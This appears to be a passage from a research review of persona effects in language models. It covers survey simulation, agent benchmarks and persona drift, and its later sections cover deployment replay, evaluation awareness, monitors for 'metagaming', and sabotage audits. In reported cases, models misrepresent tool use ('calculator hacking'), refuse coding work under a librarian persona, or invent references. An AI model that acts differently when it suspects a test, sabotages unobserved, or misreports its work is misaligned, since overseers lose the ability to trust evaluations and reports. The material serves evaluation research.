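The reason for the shrinkage isn't known. Zhou and colleagues didn't rule out prompt length, the position of the edited line or numerical precision. A single sentence might have less influence among 3,000 tokens, whatever the other tokens are. Padding a profile with irrelevant text would test this. Precision matters because most of the runs used 16-bit numbers, which have only two or three significant digits. When the researchers repeated the Qwen2.5 runs with 32-bit numbers, the base model's effects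 changed by 0.079 log odds on average, more than the effects themselves (0.064). The remaining share fell from 5.4% to 3.3%, so rounding had made the shrinkage in that model look smaller than it was. They didn't repeat the runs for the other five pairs.

The content of the profile could also be responsible. By itself, "You accept high risk" may also suggest someone young, single and self-employed, a problem of unstated facts that Gui and Toubia described. A full profile states the age, family and job, so the trait's measured effect no longer includes the effect of these assumptions.

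A single trait can still matter in a long description, at least in some trained models. The share is about 9% to 13% in the trained models for which Zhou and colleagues report it, but training had made some isolated effects very large. The typical effect of an added trait was 1.1 log odds in Qwen2.5 and 1.0 in Qwen3, enough to move an even choice to about 75% and 73%. In the other four trained models, it was 0.12 to 0.35, enough to move an even choice to between 53% and 59%.

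The profile also changed which traits mattered most. For added traits, refitting performed significantly better than shared scaling in four of the six pairs, with a 12.7-point advantage in Qwen2.5. For replaced entries, refitting had no significant advantage, but some of those tests were very small, with only two characters for one attribute.

A smaller experiment examined how attributes interfere by combining a country (the United States or India) with a preference about risk, planning or social life. In Tülu, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, further training reduced the country's influence when the preference was relevant to the question, relative to when it wasn't. It had the opposite effect in Qwen3.5, so a rule about which attribute prevails in one model may not hold in another.

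Studies of whole profiles conflict on whether more detail makes characters more distinct. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that the activations of different personas moved closer together as descriptions grew from age and gender to a full background, in models of 72 and 90 billion parameters. But *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) found that more detail made simulated characters easier to identify. A score for grouping answers by character, with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.73 with minimal profiles to 0.98 with fuller ones, mainly because similar characters became distinguishable. Both results may be right, since activations can converge while answers still differ. Neither contradicts the shrinking effects of single traits, because many small effects can add up to a distinctive character.

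### Responsiveness and human answers

Zhou and colleagues used OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions and answers, to test whether models whose answers change more with the persona are better at imitating different kinds of people. In each of eight model families, they picked the checkpoint whose answers differed most between age groups and between men and women, and the checkpoint that best matched human answers on a set of development questions. They then compared the two on other questions.

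In six model families, the more responsive checkpoint matched people's answers significantly worse, with a loss 0.15 to 1.26 nats higher. Loss rises as a model gives less probability to the answers people chose. If people split 60 to 40 on a question, a 50/50 guess has a loss of 0.69 nats, while a model that puts 99% on the majority answer has a loss of 1.85 nats.

Overconfidence of this kind caused most of the extra loss. Dividing each checkpoint's log odds by a single number, chosen to fit human answers, reduced it to at most 0.005 nats. The more responsive checkpoint was also the trained one in every family, so the comparison can't separate the effect of responsiveness from training's other effects.

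Rescaling can't correct a model that reverses the difference between two groups. The researchers took 141 differences between groups, such as married and unmarried people, that were clear in one half of the survey's respondents. The other half showed the same direction in 95% of cases. The trained models got the direction right in only 57% to 70% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, and the base models did about as badly. A large persona effect may therefore run in the opposite direction to the real difference. Lutz and colleagues found a similar problem using another measure, on which two of their five models were further from human opinion than random answers were.

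Larger models may match human answers better. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 models with human answers from 20 datasets. A score of 0 means a model did no better than treating all options as equally likely, and 100 is a perfect match. Scores rose with model size, but the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached only 40.8. Above about 10 billion parameters, trained models consistently beat their base versions, while among smaller models the base versions tended to do better. All of Zhou and colleagues' models are below that size. The methods also differed. Hu and colleagues asked the trained models to state a percentage for each option instead of reading their token probabilities, which may have avoided some of the overconfidence.

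Long profiles can still help models simulate people, even if each trait has a smaller effect in them. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas from survey respondents' backgrounds and earlier answers. These personas improved the match to the overall distribution of later answers, but were of limited use for predicting individuals' answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) likewise found that detailed personal information helped models tell participants apart, but that simulated and real answers were only modestly correlated.

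### What forced choices in small models can show

The probabilities a model gives A and B don't always indicate what it would write. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) summarises research in which the option with the highest first-token probability often differed from the written answer, especially in models that follow instructions poorly. In one of Zhou and colleagues' checks, the trained Qwen2.5 gave A and B a combined probability of as little as 0.2%, in which case the log odds compare two answers that the model would almost never give.

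*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) measured how consistently models answered when the options changed order or had letters instead of full text. It used Fleiss's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, κ was 0.15 to 0.24 for methods based on token probabilities and 0.49 when the model had to write out a valid option. In models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, κ was 0.27 to 0.53 for the token-probability methods and 0.74 when the model had to write out an option.

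Persona effects are more robust than these figures suggest, because subtraction removes any bias that is the same for both personas. When Zhou and colleagues reversed the options, the old and new effects correlated at 0.71 to 0.94, and one-parameter reuse still failed in most transfers between models. They compared the effects with written answers only in part of the survey study, where the more responsive checkpoint still did worse in the three families they could test. Open-ended requests differ even more from a choice between two letters, and *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) studies them separately.

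Persona effects in small models do not reliably predict those in large ones. In *Persona Lenses* (2026), a model that reads images separated personas with different interests about 4 to 16 times more strongly at 32 billion parameters than at 4 billion. *Persona Matters* (2026) found the reverse for steered personas, which changed the quality of short answers by an average of 0.172 in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 0.021 in one with 32 billion. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, steered personas had almost no effect on reasoning at 14 billion parameters, but their effect on instruction-following stayed strong at every size from 0.5 to 14 billion. The trend with model size evidently depends on the task and on how the experimenter sets the persona.

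The dependence on wording and model extends beyond small open models to two closely related commercial ones. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compared personas described by demographics with personas written around the scenario. The scenario-based personas raised GPT-4.1's average score by 7.4 points and lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's by 6.6. These scores measure how well a model simulates users, not the size of a persona effect.

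Zhou and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that a pattern of persona effects can predict effects on new questions within one model and still fail in another model or after a rewrite. They don't show how large the effects or the losses would be in a deployed system with hundreds of billions of parameters. The developer of the cautious engineer can't repeat the whole study on such a system, because providers rarely release base checkpoints, but comparing an old prompt with a new one requires only the deployed model. If the provider also hides token probabilities, the developer can estimate both prompts' effects by sampling answers, though this takes many more runs.

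## Persona effects in real users' requests and agent tasks

People ask language models for things like a treatment guideline, a regular expression or a business plan, and rarely for a choice between A and B. Some users assign the model a persona by adding "as a data scientist" to the request. Experimenters can use these real requests and still control the persona by deleting the role from one copy of a request and comparing the answers to the two copies.

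### Real requests with and without the role

Ji, Lee and colleagues used this method in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They searched ShareGPT90K and WildChat, two collections of real conversations with chatbots, for users who gave the model a role and then a substantial task. They wrote one version of each request with the role and one without, and kept the rest of the task the same. One pair, about detecting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries, differs only in the phrase "as a data scientist".

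They then added the same one to three formal constraints to both versions, such as using no commas, writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a fixed phrase. Software checked each answer and passed it only if it met all its constraints. A large Qwen model played the user and continued each conversation for three to five turns, where a turn is one user message and one answer.

Eight models each answered about 1,340 pairs. The same Qwen model judged the answers with yes-or-no checklists, and the share of items passed was converted to a score from 1 to 5. The checklists were based on the version without the role, so they didn't reward a model for sounding like a professor. In the table, "expert depth" covers priorities, trade-offs and edge cases. "Completeness", which the study calls procedural fidelity, measures whether a plan, program or document has all the parts it needs.

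| Model | Constraints met without persona | Constraints met with persona | Change in expert depth | Change in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | +0.99 | +0.69 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | +0.92 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 80.3% | 53.2% | +0.98 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | +0.96 | +0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | +0.39 | +0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −0.01 | −0.24 |
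| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | +0.53 | +0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | +0.05 | +0.19 |

Every model followed the constraints less often with a persona, by 17 to 30 percentage points. In one example, a user wanted a regular expression that finds German mentions of a thirteenth month's salary, and the added constraint banned commas. Without a persona, the model returned only the expression and passed. As an "analyst", it kept commas out of the expression but added an introduction and explanatory notes that contained four commas. Compliance fell most for constraints on the body of the text, such as banned words and length limits, and less for those on titles and section labels.

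Adjusting for the length of the first answer hardly changed the drop, so longer answers don't explain it. That analysis covered about 33,000 constraints, roughly as many as there would be if one answer per conversation were scored. The instruction-following result therefore seems to come from the first turn, where the two conditions differ only in the role.

The size of the drop is a little suspicious. Without a persona, the models' pass rates ranged from 75% to 89%, but with one, all eight scored between 52% and 60%. Because such different models failed at such similar rates, the rewritten requests may be part of the cause, perhaps because some roles conflict with some constraints. Checking whether the models failed on the same requests would help settle this. Personas also don't always weaken instruction-following. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, all ten steered personalities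 improved it.

### Depth and completeness

Expert personas did little for accuracy on exam questions, but here they made most models' answers deeper and more complete. The two results are compatible because an answer can cover more trade-offs without being more correct. The four judge models that Ji and colleagues compared gave conflicting results on whether personas made domain claims more correct.

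The judges agreed better on the other two scores, completeness and depth. On 200 pairs of answers from the largest Qwen model, all four judges, each from a different company, found gains in completeness (0.49 to 0.63) and depth (0.05 to 0.37). Three human annotators, who didn't know which answer had the persona, also scored depth and completeness much as the main judge did.

Part of the gain came from longer responses. In the Qwen models, the average gain in depth was 0.97 over all pairs but 0.46 among pairs of similar length, and the gain in completeness fell from 0.69 to 0.23. The persona caused the extra length, so a developer measuring its total effect would include it. The smaller figures are more useful for judging whether the model reasons differently or just writes more.

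Some of the gain may also come from personas making the model less likely to refuse. One user asked for a detailed medical case study with references to images. The model refused without a persona, but as a "Medical Researcher" it wrote the whole study, and the depth score rose from 1 to 5. It also invented references and a hospital approval. Across all the requests, personas changed the score for unsupported details only slightly, and in the Qwen models the change disappeared after adjusting for length.

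Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the exception to the general improvement. Its depth score fell by 0.01, which is not statistically significant, and its completeness score fell by 0.24, a small but clear loss. A ceiling effect can't explain this, because Claude scored 3.26 for depth without a persona, almost the same as the largest Qwen model, which gained nearly a full point with one. Llama's gain in depth was not significant either, so whether assigning an expert role helps depends on the model.

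### What the rewriting left out

The method only works for requests that still make sense without the role. Ji and colleagues removed tasks that depended on the role and requests that still contained traces of it. A request like "Play a hiring manager and interview me" has no task without the role. Personas probably matter most in such requests, but the study measures only the effect of roles that users could have omitted.

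The researchers also discarded requests whose meaning changed when they added a constraint. Their main analysis kept only tasks of medium or high "discrimination", presumably those on which better and worse answers are easy to tell apart. If so, the average effect over all role requests could be smaller. The constraints also made the remaining requests less natural. For example, a doctor is unlikely to ask for a clinical guideline without commas. The tasks and free-text answers are still far more realistic than a choice between two letters. But all the roles came from users' messages, and a role in a developer's system prompt may work differently.

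### Why only the first turn is a clean comparison

Both first answers respond to the same request. The histories then diverge, as in any longer task, and the simulated user adds to this by reacting to each answer. For example, the cautious engineer may ask for a test while the model without a persona installs the update at once. The user may then ask the engineer how to run the test and ask the other model why the website has become slow, so the second answers respond to different questions.

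Comparing whole conversations is still useful to a developer who wants to know how they turn out, but it doesn't show how the persona changes the answer to a given message. Ji and colleagues make the same distinction. Their scores for depth and completeness appear to include later turns, so those scores isolate the persona's effect less well than the instruction-following result does.

The simulated user's prompt contained the persona in both conditions, so even in a conversation without the role, the simulated user could ask questions one would ask a data scientist. This puts part of the role back into the baseline, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

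Later turns also depend on the kind of user the experimenter simulates. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), coding agents worked with a simulated user who was either neutral or an expert who found fault with everything. The fault-finding user nearly doubled the number of exchanges, from about 3.6 to 6.9. The share of tasks solved fell from 29.3% to 25.3% for GPT-5.5 and to 22.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. A persona effect measured with a neutral user may therefore not hold with a fault-finding one.

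The experimenter can script the user's messages, as with the deputy in the surgery experiment, but a scripted user can't react. The histories still diverge because each contains the model's own answers.

### Personas in agent benchmarks

An agent takes actions, such as running commands or buying products, and each action changes the input it receives next. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2025) tested whether personas unrelated to a task change how well agents perform it. It used 23 personas: three genders, six races or regions of origin, six religions and eight professions. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) attempted five benchmarks with each persona and with no persona.

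The table shows each model's score without a persona, followed by its range over the six personas for race or origin.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 78.2 (59.1 to 70.9) | 71.2 (45.0 to 77.0) | 61.7 (37.9 to 57.9) |
| Household tasks | 52.0 (46.0 to 56.0) | 86.0 (86.0 to 92.0) | 72.0 (70.0 to 76.0) |
| Operating system | 34.0 (31.9 to 38.2) | 31.9 (31.9 to 38.2) | 45.8 (43.1 to 49.3) |
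| Database | 50.7 (48.0 to 51.3) | 33.7 (32.7 to 33.7) | 55.7 (54.3 to 56.7) |
| Online shopping | 58.2 (57.2 to 58.9) | 57.0 (56.7 to 58.5) | 60.6 (60.2 to 63.6) |

The largest loss was 26.2 points, when DeepSeek played the card game as a person from Africa. Outside the card game, no persona in the table changed a score by more than 6.3 points.

The lower card-game scores are hard to interpret because the baseline lacked the short exchange that Cao and colleagues used to assign each persona before the task. In that exchange, the user named the role and the assistant gave a scripted reply offering to answer questions. All six personas lowered the score in GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, as we would expect if the exchange itself caused some of the drop. Repeating it with a neutral role would have shown how much the exchange contributed.

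Comparing personas with one another avoids this problem. DeepSeek scored 77.0 as a White person, 58.7 as a person from Europe and 45.0 as a person from Africa. An irrelevant attribute seems to have greatly affected its performance in this game, although the study gives no margins of error. The direction of the effect varied between models. DeepSeek got its best score in the table with the White persona, while Qwen3 got its worst. Christian and Buddhist personas lowered DeepSeek's score by about 18 to 23 points, but GPT-4o-mini did modestly better as a Christian.

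Cao and colleagues attribute many of the differences to social stereotypes. In household tasks, for example, GPT-4o-mini scored 88% of its baseline with a man's persona and 108% with a woman's. But the published household scores are all multiples of 2%, which suggests there were 50 tasks. If so, the model completed 23 tasks as a man and 28 as a woman. A difference of five tasks could easily be chance, particularly with 23 personas to compare.

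All five environments are simplified. In the household simulation, the agent moves between rooms and handles objects, and the shop is a simulated website. The operating-system and database tasks use real command languages, but each is a short exercise with a checkable answer and no colleagues, deadlines or earlier work. The effects were by far the largest in the card game, which least resembles a deployed agent's job, while scores changed little on the two technical benchmarks, which resemble it most. The card game result is therefore not a good reason to expect a 26-point loss in a working system.

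Even technical benchmarks leave out much of what real users' requests are like. In *RealSWE* (2026), three models solved 5 to 8 percentage points fewer of 381 programming tasks when realistic user requests replaced the original problem descriptions. This drop occurred without any change of persona and is as large as most of the persona effects on the technical benchmarks.

### Personas that agents really get

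Developers don't usually give coding agents a race or a religion. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Aider's prompt asks the model to act as an expert software developer. Hermes adds "Operate like a careful senior engineer" when it detects programming work. OpenCode tells some models that they are the best coding agent on the planet and gives others a plain job description. These personas describe the work, so the question is whether they change how the agent does that work.

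Evidence on persona effects in real users' requests and agent tasks is limited. *Agents with Feelings?* (2026) gave teams of software agents different personalities and emotions while keeping the task, workflow and job instructions fixed. The profiles changed how well the teams performed, how they revised their work and how much text they produced. When the researchers compared the best team with mixed profiles to the best team with a single shared profile, the mixed team performed better in six of eight combinations of model and task. Choosing the best teams after seeing the results exaggerates such differences. The researchers advise developers to test profiles on their own model and task.

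A persona can also conflict with the task. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a librarian persona led one frontier model to hedge and decline to write code, though nothing in its prompt told it to refuse. The persona barely affected a comparably capable model from another family. This result involves one persona and two models, and the paper calls it exploratory.

### How long an assigned persona lasts

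The experiments with longer conversations suggest that a persona's influence changes quickly. *Persistent Personas?* tested seven models playing eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 turns. The persona stayed in the system prompt throughout. In each conversation, the user either interviewed the character or asked questions that real people had put to chatbots, such as requests for recipes and travel plans. The user's messages were the same for every character and for the model without a persona.

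The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut. The characters faded towards the model's default behaviour faster in conversations where the user wanted help than in those where the user asked about the character. Conversations with a customer-service bot or a coding agent are much closer to the kind where the user wants help.

The persona's effect on safety shrank as well. At the start, models with personas were more willing than the default to answer harmful requests, but by the end they refused nearly as often. Testing only the first turn would therefore have overstated the risk for most of the conversation. Larger models kept more of the character, but even the largest lost some of it. The characters were extreme, and a milder persona, such as a cautious engineer, may fade less because it starts closer to the default.

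*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of slowing this process. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with strong or moderate ADHD symptoms telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four judge models rated the symptoms visible in those messages on a scale from 0 to 54.

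Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Roughly 8 of those 20 points had gone by the eighth message, when the student had spoken only four times. The researchers then tried three kinds of reminder, two of them both on a fixed schedule and whenever the score had moved too far:

| Intervention | Reduction in the later rate of decline | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
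| Two-sentence reminder of the persona | 22% to 27% | 10.6 to 10.9 |
| Full persona text again | 35% to 38% | 12.9 to 13.2 |
| Instruction written for the behaviour that had changed | 87% | 18.9 |

Waiting for the score to change worked no better overall than a fixed schedule. Part of the last method's advantage comes from the experiment's design, because the model that wrote the instructions saw the student's scores on the same 18 symptoms that the judges used. For example, an instruction to fidget more will raise the score for fidgeting. The method also combined several components, so the experiment can't show which ones helped.

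Some of the decline may not be a failure to stay in character. A student who has already explained how she lost her homework has no reason to explain it again, and the judges could have missed the first explanation because they saw only the latest four messages. Leins and colleagues also had no condition without a persona, so they could measure how far the student moved from its own first messages but not the effect of the persona. Still, a developer who relied on the first few messages would misjudge the rest of the conversation.

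### The default changes too

The baseline can shift during a long session, as can the persona. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assigned no personas and tested whether the trained Assistant keeps its usual manner after hours of work. It used 57 real programming sessions that 29 people had donated from two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI.

At various points in a session, they asked the model an unrelated question in a copy of the conversation, then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. They compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. When asked for its favourite programming language, one model said after the filler that it had no preferences, but chose Python after a real session. A judge rated from 0 to 3 how closely each answer kept to the Assistant's manner.

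For 17 of 23 models tested on one long session, the rating was at least 0.3 points lower after the real conversation than after the filler. Over all 57 sessions, the shift was already there at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through, and shrank slightly afterwards. Conversations from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so realistic agent work in general seems to produce the shift. Summarising the history, as coding agents do when it grows too long, made almost no difference.

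The size of the shift is uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap over all sessions was 0.165 points according to the main judge, but other judges' scores differed even on its direction. Newer models vary widely, with a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6. In the test of 23 models, all the models were given a transcript that Claude had produced, so most were continuing another model's work. Ding and colleagues haven't tested how these models drift in their own work.

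Some practical effects didn't depend on a judge. After the real session, the four Anthropic models in that test often added other text when told to output only a single command, and several other models wrote much longer answers. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner on nearly all the models. This result is less impressive because the reminder told the model that it has no aesthetic preferences, which practically dictates the answer to a question about its favourite language. On new formatting tasks, the reminder worked no better than a placebo with the same structure.

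For persona experiments, the lesson is that a persona after 500 messages needs a baseline that has also been through 500 messages.

### From one turn to a whole session

Even if neither the persona nor the default changed, the effect on a single turn would be a poor guide to the effect on a session, because small differences accumulate. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions in a session, and the cautious engineer stops to ask for approval at 2% of them while the default does so at 1%. The persona effect on any one decision is a single percentage point. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one stop is

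1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% with the persona

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% without it

The effect on the session is about 23 percentage points. If the persona fades completely after ten decisions, the chance of a stop is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ × 0.99⁹⁰, or about 67%, and the effect on the session falls to between 3 and 4 points. A test of only the first decision gives the same result in both cases.

Decisions in a real session aren't independent, which makes the session even harder to predict. If the agent stops early on and this leads a colleague to run a test, the result stays in the history and can influence the agent long after the persona has faded. Similarly, when an experimenter deletes a persona halfway through a story, the text already written can still influence the model. A developer who cares about whole sessions has to run many of them with and without the persona, because each yields only one outcome. Testing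 both conditions at several points in a session then shows whether the persona still affects the agent's decisions directly or only through the history it left behind.

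## Testing in replayed deployment contexts

Deployment replay uses real conversations instead of invented long sessions. A developer cuts a conversation after one of the user's messages and has a new model write the next reply. The user's wording and half-explained problems are genuine, and no researcher picked the situation because it seemed likely to go wrong. Few tests before release use more realistic input. Developers have used replay to compare models, and they could use the same procedure to compare personas.

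### Regenerating the next reply

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) applied replay to OpenAI's GPT-5 series. It used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software first removed identifying details.

The researchers picked user messages uniformly at random and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The candidate model then wrote the next reply in an environment built to resemble production. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. For each known kind, a grader model with fixed instructions measured the share of replies that showed it, and the researchers used that share to predict its rate in deployment. After the release, they ran the same graders on the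 new model's real traffic.

This comes close to Brunswik's representative design because the situations appear in their natural proportions. But the sample leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. Those companies write their own system prompts, so the data probably exclude most of the personas that developers assign.

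### Predicted and observed rates

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, most of them rare. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, the graders found harassment in about 63 of every 100,000 replies and disallowed self-harm content in about 4.

When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's older method uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and covers only some of the categories. In those categories, replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, while the older method correctly predicted 7.

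Predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, probably largely because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. A forecast of no change would also capture those differences. For GPT-5.4, such a forecast was about as accurate as replay overall, and replay was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories. Replay did better where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate in 8 of 11 such categories.

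The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

To find where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. Write r(5.4→5.2) for its misbehaviour rate when it continues GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it continues its own, and r(5.4) for the rate in real use. Then

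r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left bracket is the error from using another model's conversations, and the right bracket is the error from an imperfect copy of the production environment. If the three rates are 4, 6 and 12 per 100,000, the prediction is too low by a factor of 3. The conversations account for a factor of 1.5 and the environment for a factor of 2.

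In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. A perfect copy of the environment would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5. Conversations with the previous model were therefore a fairly good substitute for those with the new one. This doesn't establish whether one persona's conversations can substitute for another's.

### Three measures of evaluation awareness

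Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that someone is testing it. A model can detect a test by recognising a named psychology experiment, or by noticing a suspiciously tidy request or an implausible tool result.

Test awareness can distort the measured effect of a persona in two ways. If a model behaves impeccably both with a ruthless trader persona and in the baseline condition because it suspects a test, the measured effect is zero, whatever the model would do in deployment. The persona text can also raise suspicion, since few companies would tell a model to be ruthless, and the difference between the conditions then includes the effect of that suspicion.

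Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified whether it came from a test. A monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it follows its intended goals. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", reasoning about how someone will oversee or score the work.

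| Measure | Real traffic | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment evaluations only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

In replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real traffic. This is a large improvement on traditional tests, many of which were recognizable as tests from their format, such as exam-style questions.

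However, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that it had begun, so the earlier replies were in its own style. The comparison doesn't show whether a model would notice something odd about a history written by another model or persona.

### Replaying an agent's tools

Testers can regenerate a chat reply from the conversation alone, but to replay an agent's session they also need the files, servers and other programs it used, which have usually changed since then. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

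Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool results and read-only network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

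The original session gives the simulator less to work from when the new model takes a different path, and this is a particular problem when comparing personas. If the original agent installed an update immediately, the records contain the result of the installation but not of the backup that a cautious engineer would make first. The simulator has to invent the backup's result, so one persona would get mostly real results and the other mostly invented ones. Running the original persona again through the same simulator reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it, because that persona will tend to repeat the recorded actions.

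### Separating the task from the environment

A model can suspect a test because the task is unusual or because the surroundings look fake. In *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI. They used Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, in which one model simulates the user and the tool results while the target model does the work. To make the surroundings more realistic, they copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

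The researchers compared three sets of sessions. The first contained the institute's own everyday work with Claude Code. For the second, a model summarised the tasks in those sessions and the researchers ran them again in a simulated environment. The third used the same simulation but asked the target to help with AI safety research that it had an opportunity to sabotage. Because the real sessions and their re-creations have matching tasks, comparing them tests the effect of the environment. The researchers could then test the effect of the task by comparing the re-creations with the sabotage scenarios, since both ran in the same simulation.

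Three Claude models tried to identify the simulated session in each pair of transcripts. When the tasks were ordinary, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 was right 62% of the time, and the other two models did worse than chance. All three could distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real work, and they often mentioned the high stakes in their explanations. The simulated environment was fairly convincing to these models, and they recognized the test from the task.

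All the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but each model had produced the simulated sessions it judged, so this difference in authorship may have helped or misled it. The study also had no real sessions containing sabotage opportunities. Souly and colleagues argue that if such tasks occurred in deployment, models would be suspicious there too, and the test would still be representative. That is reasonable, but confirming it would require a real high-stakes session.

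Unprompted suspicion was less common. The Opus 4.5 preview mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by these models, GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1. Human reviewers checked some of the sessions that an automated grader had flagged, and every one they checked was a false alarm. A model that sabotages only when it is sure nobody is watching could still have passed.

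### Putting the model in a real harness

An agent harness is the software that gives a model its system prompt, tools and reminders. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran models inside real harnesses instead of imitations. Their system, DISH, starts a program such as Claude Code or Codex CLI and intercepts the messages between it and the model, so that Petri can still simulate the user and the tools.

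They combined DISH with "critique refinement", in which a copy of the target model criticises each of the auditor's planned actions. The auditor revises the action, and the copy chooses the version that looks most like real use.

The researchers then showed the target model an audit and a real transcript and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model chose the audit, so 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The table shows win rates for critique refinement on 149 varied scenarios and for DISH on 24 coding scenarios.

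| Model | Varied, plain Petri | Varied, critique refinement | Coding, plain Petri | Coding, DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, but every model still recognised most audits. For DISH, only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. This measure favours critique refinement, because copies of the target model both choose the actions and judge the result. But after critique refinement, models also remarked less often that they were being tested, which suggests that the gain doesn't come only from this overlap. DISH alone did not reduce such remarks.

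Many of these scenarios were dramatic, so Ahlqvist and colleagues repeated the institute's comparison with ordinary tasks. They began each audit with the opening message of one of 50 real Claude Code sessions, then compared the audit with the original session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method alone reached a win rate of 20%. The three older models in the institute's study had performed close to chance on ordinary tasks. Newer models may be better at spotting simulations, but the two studies also used different prompts and built the tasks differently. A simulation that deceived an older model still needs to be retested on newer ones.

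### Realism or missing nudges

Ahlqvist and colleagues also summarise a result from Gram, a Petri-like framework that David Lindner, Victoria Krakovna and Sebastian Farquhar (2026) used to audit Gemini agents. More realistic environments and fewer nudges reduced measured sabotage to near zero. A nudge is anything in a scenario that pushes the model towards the behaviour under test, such as a threat to replace the model.

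As summarised, the result combines two changes, a more realistic environment and the removal of nudges, so it doesn't show which one reduced sabotage. Realism could reduce it if models treat a crude test as a story and play the villain. Removing nudges could reduce it because the models had been responding to them. A crossed design, which also tests the other two combinations, would separate these explanations. Suppose sabotage falls from 12% in a crude environment with nudges to 1% in a realistic one without them. A rate of 1% in the crude environment without nudges would show that realism wasn't needed for the drop, while 1% in the realistic environment with nudges would show that realism was enough.

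No experiment described here measures sabotage in all four cells, but several are relevant. In the study by Ahlqvist and colleagues, more realistic audits raised the score for concerning behaviour in three of the four models, so realism doesn't always make models behave better. That score covers much more than sabotage, including flattery and false reports of completed work.

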